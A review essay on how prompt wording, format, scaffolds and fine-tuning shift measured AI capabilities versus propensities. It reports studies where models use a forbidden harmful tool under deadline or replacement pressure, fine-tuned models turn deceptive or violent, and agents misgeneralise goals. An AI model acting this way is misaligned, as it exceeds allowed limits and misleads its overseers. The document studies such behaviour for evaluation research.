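# How context changes measured AI capabilities, and whether capabilities are more robust than propensities

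## What does it mean to say that a model's capabilities are robust?

Developers and outside testers evaluate AI models, mostly large language models, to learn how they will behave in use. They usually sort these evaluations into two groups. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as solving mathematics problems or breaking into a practice network. Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do when it has several options, such as whether it reports a mistake or hides it. Evaluators often assume that a model's propensities change with the wording of a request, the pressure in a situation or further training, while its capabilities stay roughly the same.

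Comparisons of propensity and capability usually state the conditions under which propensity was measured but not those for capability. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is an example. It gave twelve models simulated jobs with two tools, one safe and one forbidden, and rigged the safe tool to always return an error. OpenAI's o3 used the forbidden tool in 2.2% of scenarios without pressure, 10.5% when messages about deadlines, money and the like could build to full strength, and 40.3% when the forbidden tool also had a harmless-sounding name. The paper then plotted each model's propensity against a single measure of general ability, its rating on LMArena, a site that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. That rating also depends on conditions, since it averages over whatever the site's visitors happened to ask, but the comparison leaves them out.

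### Capability, propensity and score

A model's capabilities are what it can do. Evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or attack a computer system, usually use the term more narrowly to mean the best performance they can find under any reasonable conditions. Under this definition, a model has the capability if it fails an intrusion exercise ten times with a bare instruction but completes it reliably with a better prompt and a command line.

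A model's propensities are what it tends to do when it could behave in several ways. For example, a coding model may be able to either fix a bug or delete the test that exposes it, and testers estimate its propensity for each by counting how often it does each.

Many papers define capability as what a model can do and propensity as what it tends to do, including *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026). Longer definitions differ in how much they specify about the surrounding conditions. *Capability Is Not Propensity* (Shah, Kartik and Karkar, 2026) defines capability as what a model can do when someone asks directly under benign conditions, and propensity as what it tends to do when the user applies pressure. In its pilot study, GPT-5.4 wrote advocacy for one side in ten invented local disputes, such as the redesign of a bike lane. When the user wanted a strong and transparent statement,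 a second language model acting as judge graded the output 1.0 for manipulation, the lowest grade on a five-point scale. When the user wanted the sharpest framing and only brief caveats, the grade rose to 2.1. With only ten scenarios, the size of the rise is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 1.8 points), though grades rose for all seven models in the study. Because these definitions count performance under pressure as propensity, they leave no way to ask whether capability holds up under pressure.

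In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) complain that evaluators routinely treat a score, such as 62.5% on MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems, as if it reflected a stable underlying capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats a benchmark score as a noisy total that combines very different questions and the test builder's choices, and a capability as the pattern that stays stable across groups of similar questions. On this view, one wrong answer is weak evidence of what the model can do, because the model may have been unlucky, the question may have been ambiguous, or the grading program may have misread a correct reply.

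### What belongs to the context

The context of a test is everything about it except the task and the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). It includes the wording, format, examples, tools, surrounding software, amount of computation and scoring rule. For example, if the same algebra problem is presented once with four answer options and once with a blank line for the answer, the task is the same but the context differs.

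The context of a test can include few-shot examples, a scaffold and a token budget. Few-shot examples are solved examples placed in the prompt before the question, such as three completed long divisions before a fourth. A scaffold, or harness, is software that gives a model tools, memory and a working loop. A simple one runs the model's code, returns any error message and prompts the model to try again. (Evaluators also use "harness" for the code that poses the questions and scores the answers.) A token budget limits how much text, including reasoning, the model may read and write on one attempt. Tokens are words or pieces of words. If a model uses up a budget of 100,000 tokens before it finishes, the tester records a failure.

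Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best through prompting, tools, extra compute or fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). For example, a tester who sees a model fail might rewrite the instructions, add a calculator and double the token budget. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a comparison of eight developers, gives similar examples and records the use of flexible token limits in tests of cyberattack skills. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models, uses the word more broadly to cover propensities as well as capabilities. In this sense, the tester tries to bring out the full range of both that someone could plausibly reach. An evaluator can therefore search for a model's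 worst tendency in the same way as for its best skill, although the two searches have different histories.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so strictly it produces another model, yet under the Code a fine-tuned variant can be a version of the same model. Filters and system prompts (standing instructions from the developer) raise a related difficulty, because a test can measure the model alone or the model together with them. Voudouris and colleagues compare a model behind safety filters to a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass is as fragile as before, and testing the box with the glass inside measures something else. They advise stating which object the measurement concerns. In what follows, the weights are the model, filters and system prompts are part of the context, and a fine-tuned copy is a new model that may or may not share the original's abilities.

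### A notation for scores

The function s(m, t, c) gives the success rate of model m on task t in context c. It is a rate because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. If a model succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts, the estimate of s is 60%. For a propensity, t is a situation and "success" means that the behaviour occurs, so the notation covers o3's use of the forbidden tool as well as a correct proof. Shah and colleagues index their results in almost the same way, by model, scenario, condition and any protective instruction.

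A published score summarises s over a limited set of contexts C, and the evaluator chooses both C and the method of summary. A hypothetical model might solve a problem in 50% of attempts when given the bare question, 20% after a clumsy rewording, 60% with a few solved examples in the prompt, and 90% with a code tool and a long token budget.

| Summary | Formula | Result | What the figure answers |
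|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed context | s(m, t, c₀), with c₀ the bare question | 50% | How does the model do on the standard version of the test? |
| Mean | average of s(m, t, c) over C | 55% | How does it do on a typical version? |
| Maximum | highest s(m, t, c) in C | 90% | How well can it do with the best help on offer? |
| Minimum | lowest s(m, t, c) in C | 20% | What can a user count on in the worst of these conditions? |

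All four results correctly describe the same model. The mean also depends on the weight each result gets. If nine in ten users type the clumsy wording, the average over actual use is far below 55%. An elicitation gap is the difference between the score a model got on a test and the score it would get with better elicitation. Here, the gap is 40 points for a tester who used only the bare question.

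Evaluators do not consistently use one summary for capabilities and another for propensities. Teams that test for dangerous capabilities look for the maximum, but benchmarks report averages. Voudouris and colleagues describe the usual practice as average-case for capabilities and worst-case for propensities, because red-teamers (testers who attack a model to provoke bad behaviour) report the most alarming thing they find. *PropensityBench* combines worst-case and average measures. It counts a scenario against a model if the model uses the forbidden tool at any point as the pressure increases, then averages the results over scenarios.

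### The assumption, in two claims

The capability-robustness assumption is that a model's capabilities stay much the same across contexts that shift its propensities. It contains two claims, and evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the other.

The stability claim is only about capabilities. Let t be a task that tests an ability, and let C be a set of reasonable contexts, including ones that change how the model behaves. The claim is that s(m, t, c) and s(m, t, c′) differ by at most a small margin for any two contexts c and c′ in C. Evaluators who define capability as a maximum need only a weaker claim, that the model's best result in the contexts they tried is close to its best result in the contexts where people will later use it.

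The comparative claim is that, over the same set C, s varies less when t tests an ability than when t tests a choice between behaviours. This claim and the stability claim can each be true without the other. If an ability score varies by 20 points and a rate of harmful choices by 40, only the comparative claim is true. If the ability score varies by three points and the rate by one, only the stability claim is true.

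Both claims depend on which contexts count as reasonable. Every model fails every task with a token budget of zero, and no one concludes from this that its abilities are fragile. But if evaluators excluded every context that hurts performance, the stability claim would be true only because of how they chose the contexts. Evaluators can reasonably disagree about cases between these extremes, such as a question in an unusual format or a scaffold that works well with one company's models and badly with another's.

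Some definitions of capability include robustness. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a behaviour as a capability only if the model's average performance, over a range of questions and prompts, stays significantly above a baseline and holds up under minor changes of meaning in either. Capabilities in this sense are robust to small rewordings by definition, and the open question is how many of the things evaluators call capabilities would qualify. The paper also separates latent capabilities, which prompting or intervention inside the model can bring out, from absent ones, which need training. Context still matters under this definition, because some contexts reveal a latent capability and others do not.

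Whether a model's propensities change more than its capabilities can depend on the scale the evaluator picks. Under pressure, o3's use of the forbidden tool rose from 2.2% to 10.5%, which is 8.3 percentage points, or nearly a fivefold increase. An ability score that went from 60% to 68.3% would also rise by 8.3 points, but by less than a seventh of its starting value. The limits of a scale matter too. In the pilot by Shah and colleagues, the Claude models scored 5.0 out of 5 for usefulness on the tasks that tested cooperative skill directly, and a model with the maximum score can lose a good deal of ability before its score starts to fall.

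### Why it matters

A developer typically tests a model before release, and other people then use it for months with prompts, tools and budgets that the testers never tried. If the model's capabilities stay stable across these changes, a competent test that found no dangerous ability also applies to those later uses. Otherwise, the result covers only the contexts tested and perhaps a little beyond. Existing safety rules already guard against this possibility. The example safety framework from METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sets trigger points for repeating evaluations during development and deployment, requires strong elicitation so that testers do not underestimate a model, and adds safety margins. Some of this addresses changes in the model itself, but the elicitation requirement makes sense only if context can hide ability. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*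 requires developers to demonstrate "external validity", meaning that test results can serve as a proxy for behaviour outside the test, for example by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one.

Whether capabilities are more robust than propensities affects how to argue that a model is safe. If they are, a developer has reason to base its argument on what the model cannot do, for as long as that remains true, and to treat evidence of good behavior as no longer valid once circumstances change. If they are not, the developer loses one of the main reasons to prefer arguments based on what the model cannot do.

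### Three positions

On one view, capabilities really are more robust than propensities, because training gives a model knowledge and skills that persist across situations, while what it does with them depends heavily on cues in the situation.

A rival view is that capabilities only seem more robust than propensities because of how evaluators summarise results. Evaluators tend to report a model's best capability result but its average propensity, and adding contexts in which the model does badly can lower an average but not a maximum.

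The remaining position is that neither a capability nor a propensity is a single number, so a comparison should look at how each responds as conditions change. Voudouris and colleagues treat both as dispositions, which are properties defined by what a system would do under given conditions. In their account, capabilities vary with the demands of a task and propensities with the incentives in a situation. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) similarly object to propensity scores that reduce behaviour to one statistic, because that statistic changes with the mix of situations in the benchmark.

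## Why think that capabilities persist while propensities shift?

One line in a system prompt can make a polite model rude, but no prompt will make a model fluent in Hungarian if its training contained none. Examples like this make it attractive to assume that capabilities are more robust than propensities, and evaluators more often build this assumption into their methods than argue for it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues come closest to stating it openly. They write that capability evaluation is moving toward "distribution-invariant capability constructs" while propensity evaluation still relies on simple aggregates. A distribution-invariant estimate of ability holds when the mix of questions changes, but it could still move when someone rewords the prompt, so their remark supports only part of the assumption. They also think researchers can make the same transition for propensities, and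 they propose a mathematical model for doing so.

Elsewhere the assumption is built into the experiments. *PropensityBench* treats a model's choice between two tools as a pure measure of propensity, which assumes that the model stays competent with both tools as the pressure rises. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), a study of the side effects of fine-tuning, counts a change in behaviour only if it does not come from a loss of capability. It flags a model as a doubtful case if its ability scores fall by more than five points while its misbehaviour rises. This precaution is sensible, but researchers who take it will tend to treat a change in ability as a contaminated measurement, when it may be evidence against the assumption.

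### An older version in reinforcement learning

The idea is older than safety testing of chatbots. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect reward in an environment such as a video game. Vladimir Mikulik's forum post *2-D Robustness* (2019) proposed describing an agent's behaviour in a new environment along two axes, one for how well its skills carry over and one for how well its goal does. Safety researchers worry most about an agent that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal, because it can do a lot of damage, while an agent that loses its skills achieves little whatever its goal.

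Langosco and colleagues produced such a case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still got past the obstacles, but they often ran by the coin and continued to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, and the agents had learned something closer to going right. Placing the coin randomly in even a small share of the training levels made agents ignore it much less often.

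The experiment shows that an agent can keep its skill in a new setting but fail to pursue the intended goal. It is weaker evidence that skill is generally more durable than goals, because the researchers changed the one feature that training had left ambiguous and kept the same kinds of obstacle. With unfamiliar obstacles, the agents might have lost their skill as well, and the researchers would have called that an ordinary failure to generalise.

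### The argument from training cost

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that the capabilities of advanced AI will generalise further than its alignment. His reason was that training keeps correcting a system's wrong beliefs about the world, because they cause mistakes on many different tasks, but does not correct a wrong goal as long as that goal and the intended one lead to the same actions. The CoinRun agents fit this account, since a mistimed jump lost them reward in any level, while their habit of running right lost them none until the coin moved.

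A second argument is that changing a model's tendencies takes less training than giving it new skills. Developers first train a language model to predict a huge body of text, which teaches it the skills of many kinds of writer, including careless and dishonest ones. Much shorter training then makes it favour some of these ways of writing over others. On this view, a tendency is a selection among skills the model already has, so a prompt or a little extra training can change it, whereas a missing skill has to be built, which a prompt cannot do.

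If this is right, a context that changes a model's choices should barely change its ability scores, and a small amount of fine-tuning should shift its tendencies much more than its skills. Signs of the new tendency should also be detectable in the model before the fine-tuning. Anyone able to fine-tune a competent, well-behaved model could use a few thousand examples to make it behave badly while remaining competent. Testers would then have to repeat their behavioural tests after every such change, but could keep their ability results.

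The cost argument supports only part of the assumption. It explains why no prompt can supply a skill that the model lacks, which puts a ceiling on the model's best performance, but not why a prompt could not stop a model from using a skill it has. If a prompt can select a careless writing style, the model will probably also do worse at algebra, and its ability score will fall for the same reason that its style changed. How far this happens depends on whether skills learned in one style carry over to another, which has to be tested separately.

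### Propensities under pressure

*PropensityBench* is some of the clearest evidence that context moves propensities. Sehwag and colleagues wrote 979 scenarios about cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and models that copy themselves or gather resources. They combined each scenario with six kinds of pressure, such as deadlines, financial losses and threats to replace the model, making 5,874 tasks. In each task, the model has a safe tool and a forbidden one, and its instructions name the forbidden tool and explain the harm it would do. The safe tool keeps returning errors, with a note that the fault lies elsewhere in the system, and the model then receives twelve increasingly urgent messages. In the deadline version, the time left shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour, and the senders rise in rank from automated notices to executives or board members.

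Across the twelve models, the average share of scenarios in which a model used the forbidden tool rose from 18.6% without pressure to 46.9% with it. The rise for o3 was among the smallest, at about eight points, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 3.7% to 77.8%. The average reached 64.2% when the forbidden tool also had an innocuous name, although the instructions still described the same harmful consequences. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) gives the example of renaming "use_fake_data" as "use_synthetic_data".

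Part of the rise under pressure may come from how the benchmark counts failures. A run without pressure has one round of up to twelve turns, while a full run has up to thirteen rounds, and using the forbidden tool once in any round counts against the model. A model with a constant 5% chance of using the tool in each round would use it at least once in about 49% of thirteen-round runs, even if pressure had no effect. For some models, including GPT-4o, more than 90% of the forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests the messages mattered, although each message also opened a new round. The comparison between tool names does not have this problem, because both versions ran through all the rounds.

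The researchers also asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool. On average, the models answered correctly in more than 99% of scenarios, so they evidently knew the rule they later broke. This is the closest the benchmark comes to measuring knowledge and behaviour side by side, but knowing a rule is a very easy test of ability. The safe tool's failures don't show whether pressure also makes a model worse at its job, because that tool cannot succeed. The safe tool also often needs inputs that the model must first collect with other tools, while the forbidden tool needs none. A model that struggled to collect them could end up using the forbidden tool partly for lack of skill.

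Sehwag and colleagues conclude that general capability is largely decoupled from propensity, because the models' propensity scores and LMArena ratings had a correlation of only about 0.10 in magnitude. The correlation compares different models, so it doesn't test the assumption that a single model's capabilities are robust across contexts. It would be the same even if every model's abilities collapsed under pressure. Twelve models are also too few to establish decoupling, since with so few, a correlation of 0.10 is compatible with true values from about −0.5 to 0.6.

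Propensities can also shift without any pressure. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave 25 open models personality questionnaires with the questions in 250 random orders. Reordering alone could produce large shifts. Larger models were steadier, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared nine models on eleven traits, such as anger and fear, across five deployment contexts. Agreement between the contexts' rankings of the models averaged 0.66 on Kendall's W, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement. No ranking stayed the same across all five contexts.

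None of these results shows whether ability scores would have changed less. Reordering the questions in a mathematics test might also change the score. To establish whether capabilities are more robust than propensities, researchers would need to apply the same changes to both kinds of test.

### What narrow fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning experiments come closer, because some also measure ability. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model then expressed a willingness to harm people in conversations unrelated to programming. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers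 were interesting, but 6% on the 48 questions they had registered in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and twelve open models. They fine-tuned two copies of each open model on 5,400 code examples, one on insecure code and one on secure code, and had both complete 240 neutral sentence openings. One opening was about what the speaker would do to someone who betrayed their trust. The secure copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure copy wrote about threatening the person with a gun. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the twelve open models did so in both training runs, and those two had more than 200 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice produced misalignment in all twelve.

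Other replications have found large effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, narrowly fine-tuned in medicine, finance and sports, on prompts from outside those fields. Their answers were misaligned 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively.

These results show that brief training can change behaviour broadly. Schreiber and Goldstein address only for the narrow task whether the models kept their abilities. The models that became misaligned had learned, on average, 93% of the insecure-coding task before the misalignment appeared, so a developer could often stop training in time. But writing insecure code is hardly a new skill for a model that could already program, so this figure mostly reflects how quickly one tendency changed relative to another.

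Domingues and colleagues measured general ability directly. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, on 3,202 prompts, leaving out those from the same field as the training data. They scored the change in each behaviour as (r′ − r) / (1 − r), where r is its rate before fine-tuning and r′ is its rate after. This is the rise as a share of the largest possible rise, so a behaviour that went from 50% to 75% would score 0.5. They measured ability with three standard tests, ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice knowledge), GSM8K (mathematics word problems) and IFEval (following instructions). The table shows averages over the thirteen datasets.

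| Model | Rise in bad behaviour (0 to 1) | Change in ability (points) | Change in share of coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
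| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

This is good evidence that capabilities are more robust than propensities. In six of the eight models, ability changed by less than two points, and four of those six behaved considerably worse. The other two, Ministral-3-14B and Gemma-3-4B, lost about six points each. Domingues and colleagues accept that some of Ministral's bad behaviour may reflect lost ability, since a less capable model will give more false answers.

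The first two columns of figures use different scales, which exaggerates the contrast. Gemma-4-31B, for example, scored 0.425 on deception, but the models were already deceptive by this measure in 46% to 70% of answers before fine-tuning. The actual rise was therefore roughly 13 to 23 points, still far larger than the change in its ability. Averaging may also hide changes in ability. If one dataset raised a model's score by four points and another lowered it by four, the average would show no change.

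The last column is harder to reconcile with stable capabilities. An answer counts as coherent if another language model, acting as judge, rated it as understanding the prompt and responding meaningfully. The share of coherent answers fell by at least 11 points in six models, including Qwen3-8B, whose ability score rose. Giving a sensible answer to an open question is an ability by any ordinary definition. Four of these six models largely kept the abilities that the three tests measured but lost some of this one, while Ministral-3-14B and Gemma-3-4B lost some of both. Domingues and colleagues also excluded incoherent answers when calculating rates of bad behaviour, so where coherence fell a lot, those rates describe a smaller and perhaps unusual set of answers.

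Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, which matters because three of Schreiber and Goldstein's open models showed misalignment in one run but not in the other. A fine-tuned copy is a new model, so these experiments do not show how one model responds to different contexts, including whether its ability scores stay the same under a new prompt. They do test the idea that tendencies are easier to change than skills.

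### Does fine-tuning select tendencies that were already there?

The argument from the amount of training needed also implies that fine-tuning brings out tendencies the model already had. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations (the internal numbers a model computes as it reads) on the evaluation prompts before any narrow fine-tuning. They could predict from these activations how well aligned the models' answers would be after fine-tuning. This suggests that the original model partly determines where misalignment will appear, although such a prediction does not show what causes it.

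Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned lost more alignment after fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.60. They suggest that fine-tuning wears away existing alignment, but acknowledge that these models may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind. Models that start near the top of a scale also have further to fall, which could explain part of the correlation.

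The most direct support comes from experiments that change the prompt but not the weights. Afonin and colleagues, cited by Schreiber and Goldstein, put examples of bad medical or security advice in the prompt and got misaligned answers to unrelated questions 2% to 17% of the time. Insecure code in the prompt had no such effect. Since the weights stayed the same, the model must already have been able to produce those answers.

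Some tendencies, however, are hard to change. Training on insecure code failed to produce consistent misalignment in ten of Schreiber and Goldstein's twelve open models, and Qwen3.8-27B barely changed on any of the thirteen datasets that Domingues and colleagues used. They suspect that their training method, which adjusts a small add-on to the weights, left much of this model's unusual architecture untouched. A tendency can also persist without showing, as evaluators usually expect of skills. In an experiment that Schreiber and Goldstein cite, Tan and colleagues changed the training data for GPT-4.1-mini and cut its misalignment from about 20% to 3%, but targeted prompts could bring much of it back.

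These studies show that a few thousand examples can change a model's tendencies, but none of them used the same amount of training to try to teach a model a skill it lacked. They therefore don't test the claim that teaching a skill takes more training than changing a tendency. That claim rests mainly on the enormous size of pretraining, which also gave the model the tendencies that later training selects from.

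## How much do wording, format and few-shot examples move a score?

Researchers test how a model's ability scores respond to context by changing only the prompt, mostly in ways that leave the task the same. They reorder the solved examples, put a different character between them, or label the answer options with digits instead of letters. They usually report the spread, which is the best score minus the worst over all the versions they tried.

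### Reversing two examples

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, two labelled film reviews and had it label others as positive or negative. The 2.7-billion-parameter version was right 88.5% of the time when the negative example came first, but 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing, when the positive example came first. With four examples, changing only their order could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

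Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found no order of few-shot examples that worked well across models. They tried 24 orders of the same four examples on several sizes of GPT-3 and its predecessor GPT-2. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion-parameter one. Between the 2.7-billion and 175-billion versions of GPT-3, the rank correlation of the orders' scores was 0.05, so an order's rank on one version was almost no help in predicting its rank on the other. An evaluator who tunes a prompt on one model therefore cannot assume it is fair to another.

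### What the errors had in common

Zhao and colleagues found three biases in GPT-3's answers. The model overused whichever answer came last in the examples. After three positive reviews and then a negative one in the prompt, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although half of them were positive. It also repeated answers from the prompt. On factual questions, 50.2% of its answers matched one of the four in the examples, when only 24.7% should have. It also favoured words that are common in its training text. When it sorted entries into 14 equally common categories, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

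These biases have little to do with whether the model can tell a good review from a bad one. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "positive" a high probability for almost every review, but a higher one for good reviews than for bad ones. Raising the cutoff for calling a review positive from the usual 50% to 68% would have made the model right 94% of the time.

The researchers turned this into a correction that needs no extra data. They replaced the review with a meaningless input such as "N/A" and recorded the probability p₀ that the model gave each label. They then divided the probability p of each label on a real review by p₀ and chose the label with the highest result:

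answer = the label y with the largest p(y) / p₀(y)

In the paper's example, the model scored "N/A" as 61.8% positive and 38.2% negative. If it scored a real review as 60% positive and 40% negative, the uncorrected answer would be "positive". Dividing the review's scores by those for "N/A" gives 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the corrected answer is "negative". The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points, and on some tasks the corrected 2.7-billion-parameter version beat the uncorrected 175-billion-parameter one.

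When Lu and colleagues applied the same correction to GPT-2, its scores rose a lot but still varied widely with the order of the examples. Lopsided answers therefore explain only part of the sensitivity to order, and the rest comes from something else in how the model uses its examples.

### Colons and capital letters

The order of the examples in a prompt could reasonably affect a score, since examples carry information, but punctuation carries almost none. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote rules that generate equivalent formats for a prompt by changing only separators, spacing, capitalization and item numbering. They tested LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models on 53 tasks in which the model picks from a fixed set of answers.

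The largest spread in this comparison was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, but the median across models and tasks was 7.5 points with ten random formats per task. In a task that involved sorting short passages into four kinds of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing among four equally common categories would give 25%, so 4.3% suggests that the colons pushed the model towards particular wrong categories, much as the last example did for GPT-3.

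The spread between a model's best and worst formats can overstate the effect of format, because chance alone produces some spread. If a model's true accuracy were 50% in every format, and the format only changed which questions it got right, the best and worst of ten formats could still differ by about five points on 1,000 questions. The spread also grows with the number of formats tested, since a new format can widen it but not narrow it. Sclar and colleagues expected about 17% of tasks to gain at least five points of spread when they went from ten formats to twenty.

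The changes affected comparisons between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points in another format. Both results were statistically significant in about three quarters of those reversals, so noise does not explain most of them.

### One character between the examples

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the solved examples in few-shot tests. They tried 30 separators, including a comma, a hash and a new line, on Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with a smaller test of OpenAI's GPT-4o. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, the choice of separator changed scores by up to 18.3 points for Llama-3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen and 29.4 for Gemma.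 The researchers could put any of the models they ranked in first place by choosing the separator.

The effect depended heavily on the test. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen's spread was 1.8 points and the smaller Llama's was 5.8. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Qwen's spread was 5.1 points and the smaller Llama's was 29.1.

Some of this came from the model failing to work out where one example ended and the next began. When Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt naming the separator, Llama-3.1-70B's average score on CommonsenseQA rose from 52.2% to 77.8%, and the spread across separators fell from 40 points to about 18. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the same line raised the average by 28 points but widened the spread from 29 points to about 46, because it helped much more with some separators than with others. When the smaller Llama had to look up an entry in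 a list, its attention to the correct entry was 25% stronger if new lines rather than spaces separated the entries. A bad separator seems to make the relevant part of the prompt harder for the model to pick out.

The same paper also found a model whose score barely changed with the separator. A copy of Llama-3.2-3B that the researchers fine-tuned on a public set of instructions scored between 57.0% and 58.1% on MMLU across all 30 separators. Mixing separators during fine-tuning, which they had hoped would help, brought no consistent gain over ordinary fine-tuning. Without scores for the model before fine-tuning, it is unclear whether the extra training caused this stability. The result does show that a small model's score can stay steady on the same test where larger models' scores moved by 16 to 29 points.

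### Twenty-six versions of the same questions

Most of these studies report how far a total score moves, but not whether the same questions change each time. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) recorded every answer separately, in a design called the fragility grid. Twelve open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), with 3 to 70 billion parameters, answered the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions. Each question had four options and one correct answer, and the questions came from ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions).

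Every model answered every question in 26 configurations, built from three choices that an evaluator has to make:

- Option order: the original order or one of five fixed shuffles.
- Prompt format: letters with full stops, letters in brackets, digits, or an instruction to pick the best choice.
- Scoring method: a program reads the answer the model writes, or it works out which option's text the model finds most probable as a continuation of the question.

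Four formats in six orders make 24 configurations with written answers. The probability method scores each option separately, so order makes no difference, and the method adds only two more configurations, which differ slightly in wording. Parupudi compared the other configurations against a reference that used letters, the original order and written answers.

Let x(i, c) be 1 if the model gets question i right in configuration c, and 0 otherwise. The grid then gives three accuracies for each model:

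- Robust accuracy is the share of questions with x(i, c) = 1 in all 26 configurations.
- Reference accuracy is the share with x(i, c₀) = 1, where c₀ is the reference.
- Optimistic accuracy is the share with x(i, c) = 1 in at least one configuration.

For gemma4-31b, the best model in the reference configuration, they were 0.04, 0.88 and 0.98. Its scores in single configurations ran from 31% to 89%. Its robust accuracy of 0.04 is far below even the lowest of these scores because the model failed on different questions in different configurations, and one failure removes a question from the count. On average across the twelve models, 85% of the answers that were right in the reference configuration were wrong in at least one other.

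Parupudi then ranked the models by reference accuracy and compared each with its neighbour, using only the questions that both models answered stably, meaning always right or always wrong. In five of the eleven pairs, the models had identical results on these questions. In four they differed on a single question, and in the other two the differences cancelled out. On average, questions that flipped for at least one model in the pair accounted for 95.7% of the gap between neighbours.

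The top model also depended on the configuration. Gemma4-31b scored highest in 16 of the 26 configurations, usually by a wide margin, and qwen3-14b in eight, including all six with digit labels. Llama3.3-70b and mixtral-8x7b each won one of the two configurations that used the probability method, by one and three questions respectively. Those two wins are less solid, because a few different answers could have reversed them. Mixtral-8x7b was eleventh of twelve in the reference configuration, and it no longer won any configuration when TruthfulQA was excluded.

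### Is the ability changing, or the way the answer is read?

The probability method accounts for much of the widest range in the grid. In the original option order, gemma4-31b scored at least 41% in every format with written answers, so its low of 31% almost certainly came from the probability method. In that method the model sees the question without the options, and the program calculates the average log-probability per token of each option's text. A question that begins "Which of the following" makes little sense without the list. A correct option can also score lower than a wrong one because it uses rarer words, which is similar to the bias towards common words that Zhao and colleagues found. This is arguably a different task from choosing among four visible answers, so a low score is weak evidence that the model doesn't know the answer. Parupudi includes the method because it is the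 default in widely used evaluation software, but accepts that someone who rejects it for chat models would find a smaller effect.

When models write out their answers, the scoring program can misread them. The reference prompt ends by telling the model to answer with the letter only, while the digit version ends with "Answer (1-4):" and does not ask for the digit alone. The models could write at most eight tokens, and the program marked any reply without a recognisable letter or digit as wrong. A model that began with a polite sentence could therefore reach the limit before giving its answer. The program also converted replies to capitals before searching for a lone A, B, C or D, so it could read the word "a" in such a sentence as option A. In the digit configurations no model scored above 63%, against 87% to 89% for gemma4-31b in the comparable letter configurations. Parupudi leaves separating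 wrong answers from unreadable ones to future work, so it is not known how much of this drop is lost ability.

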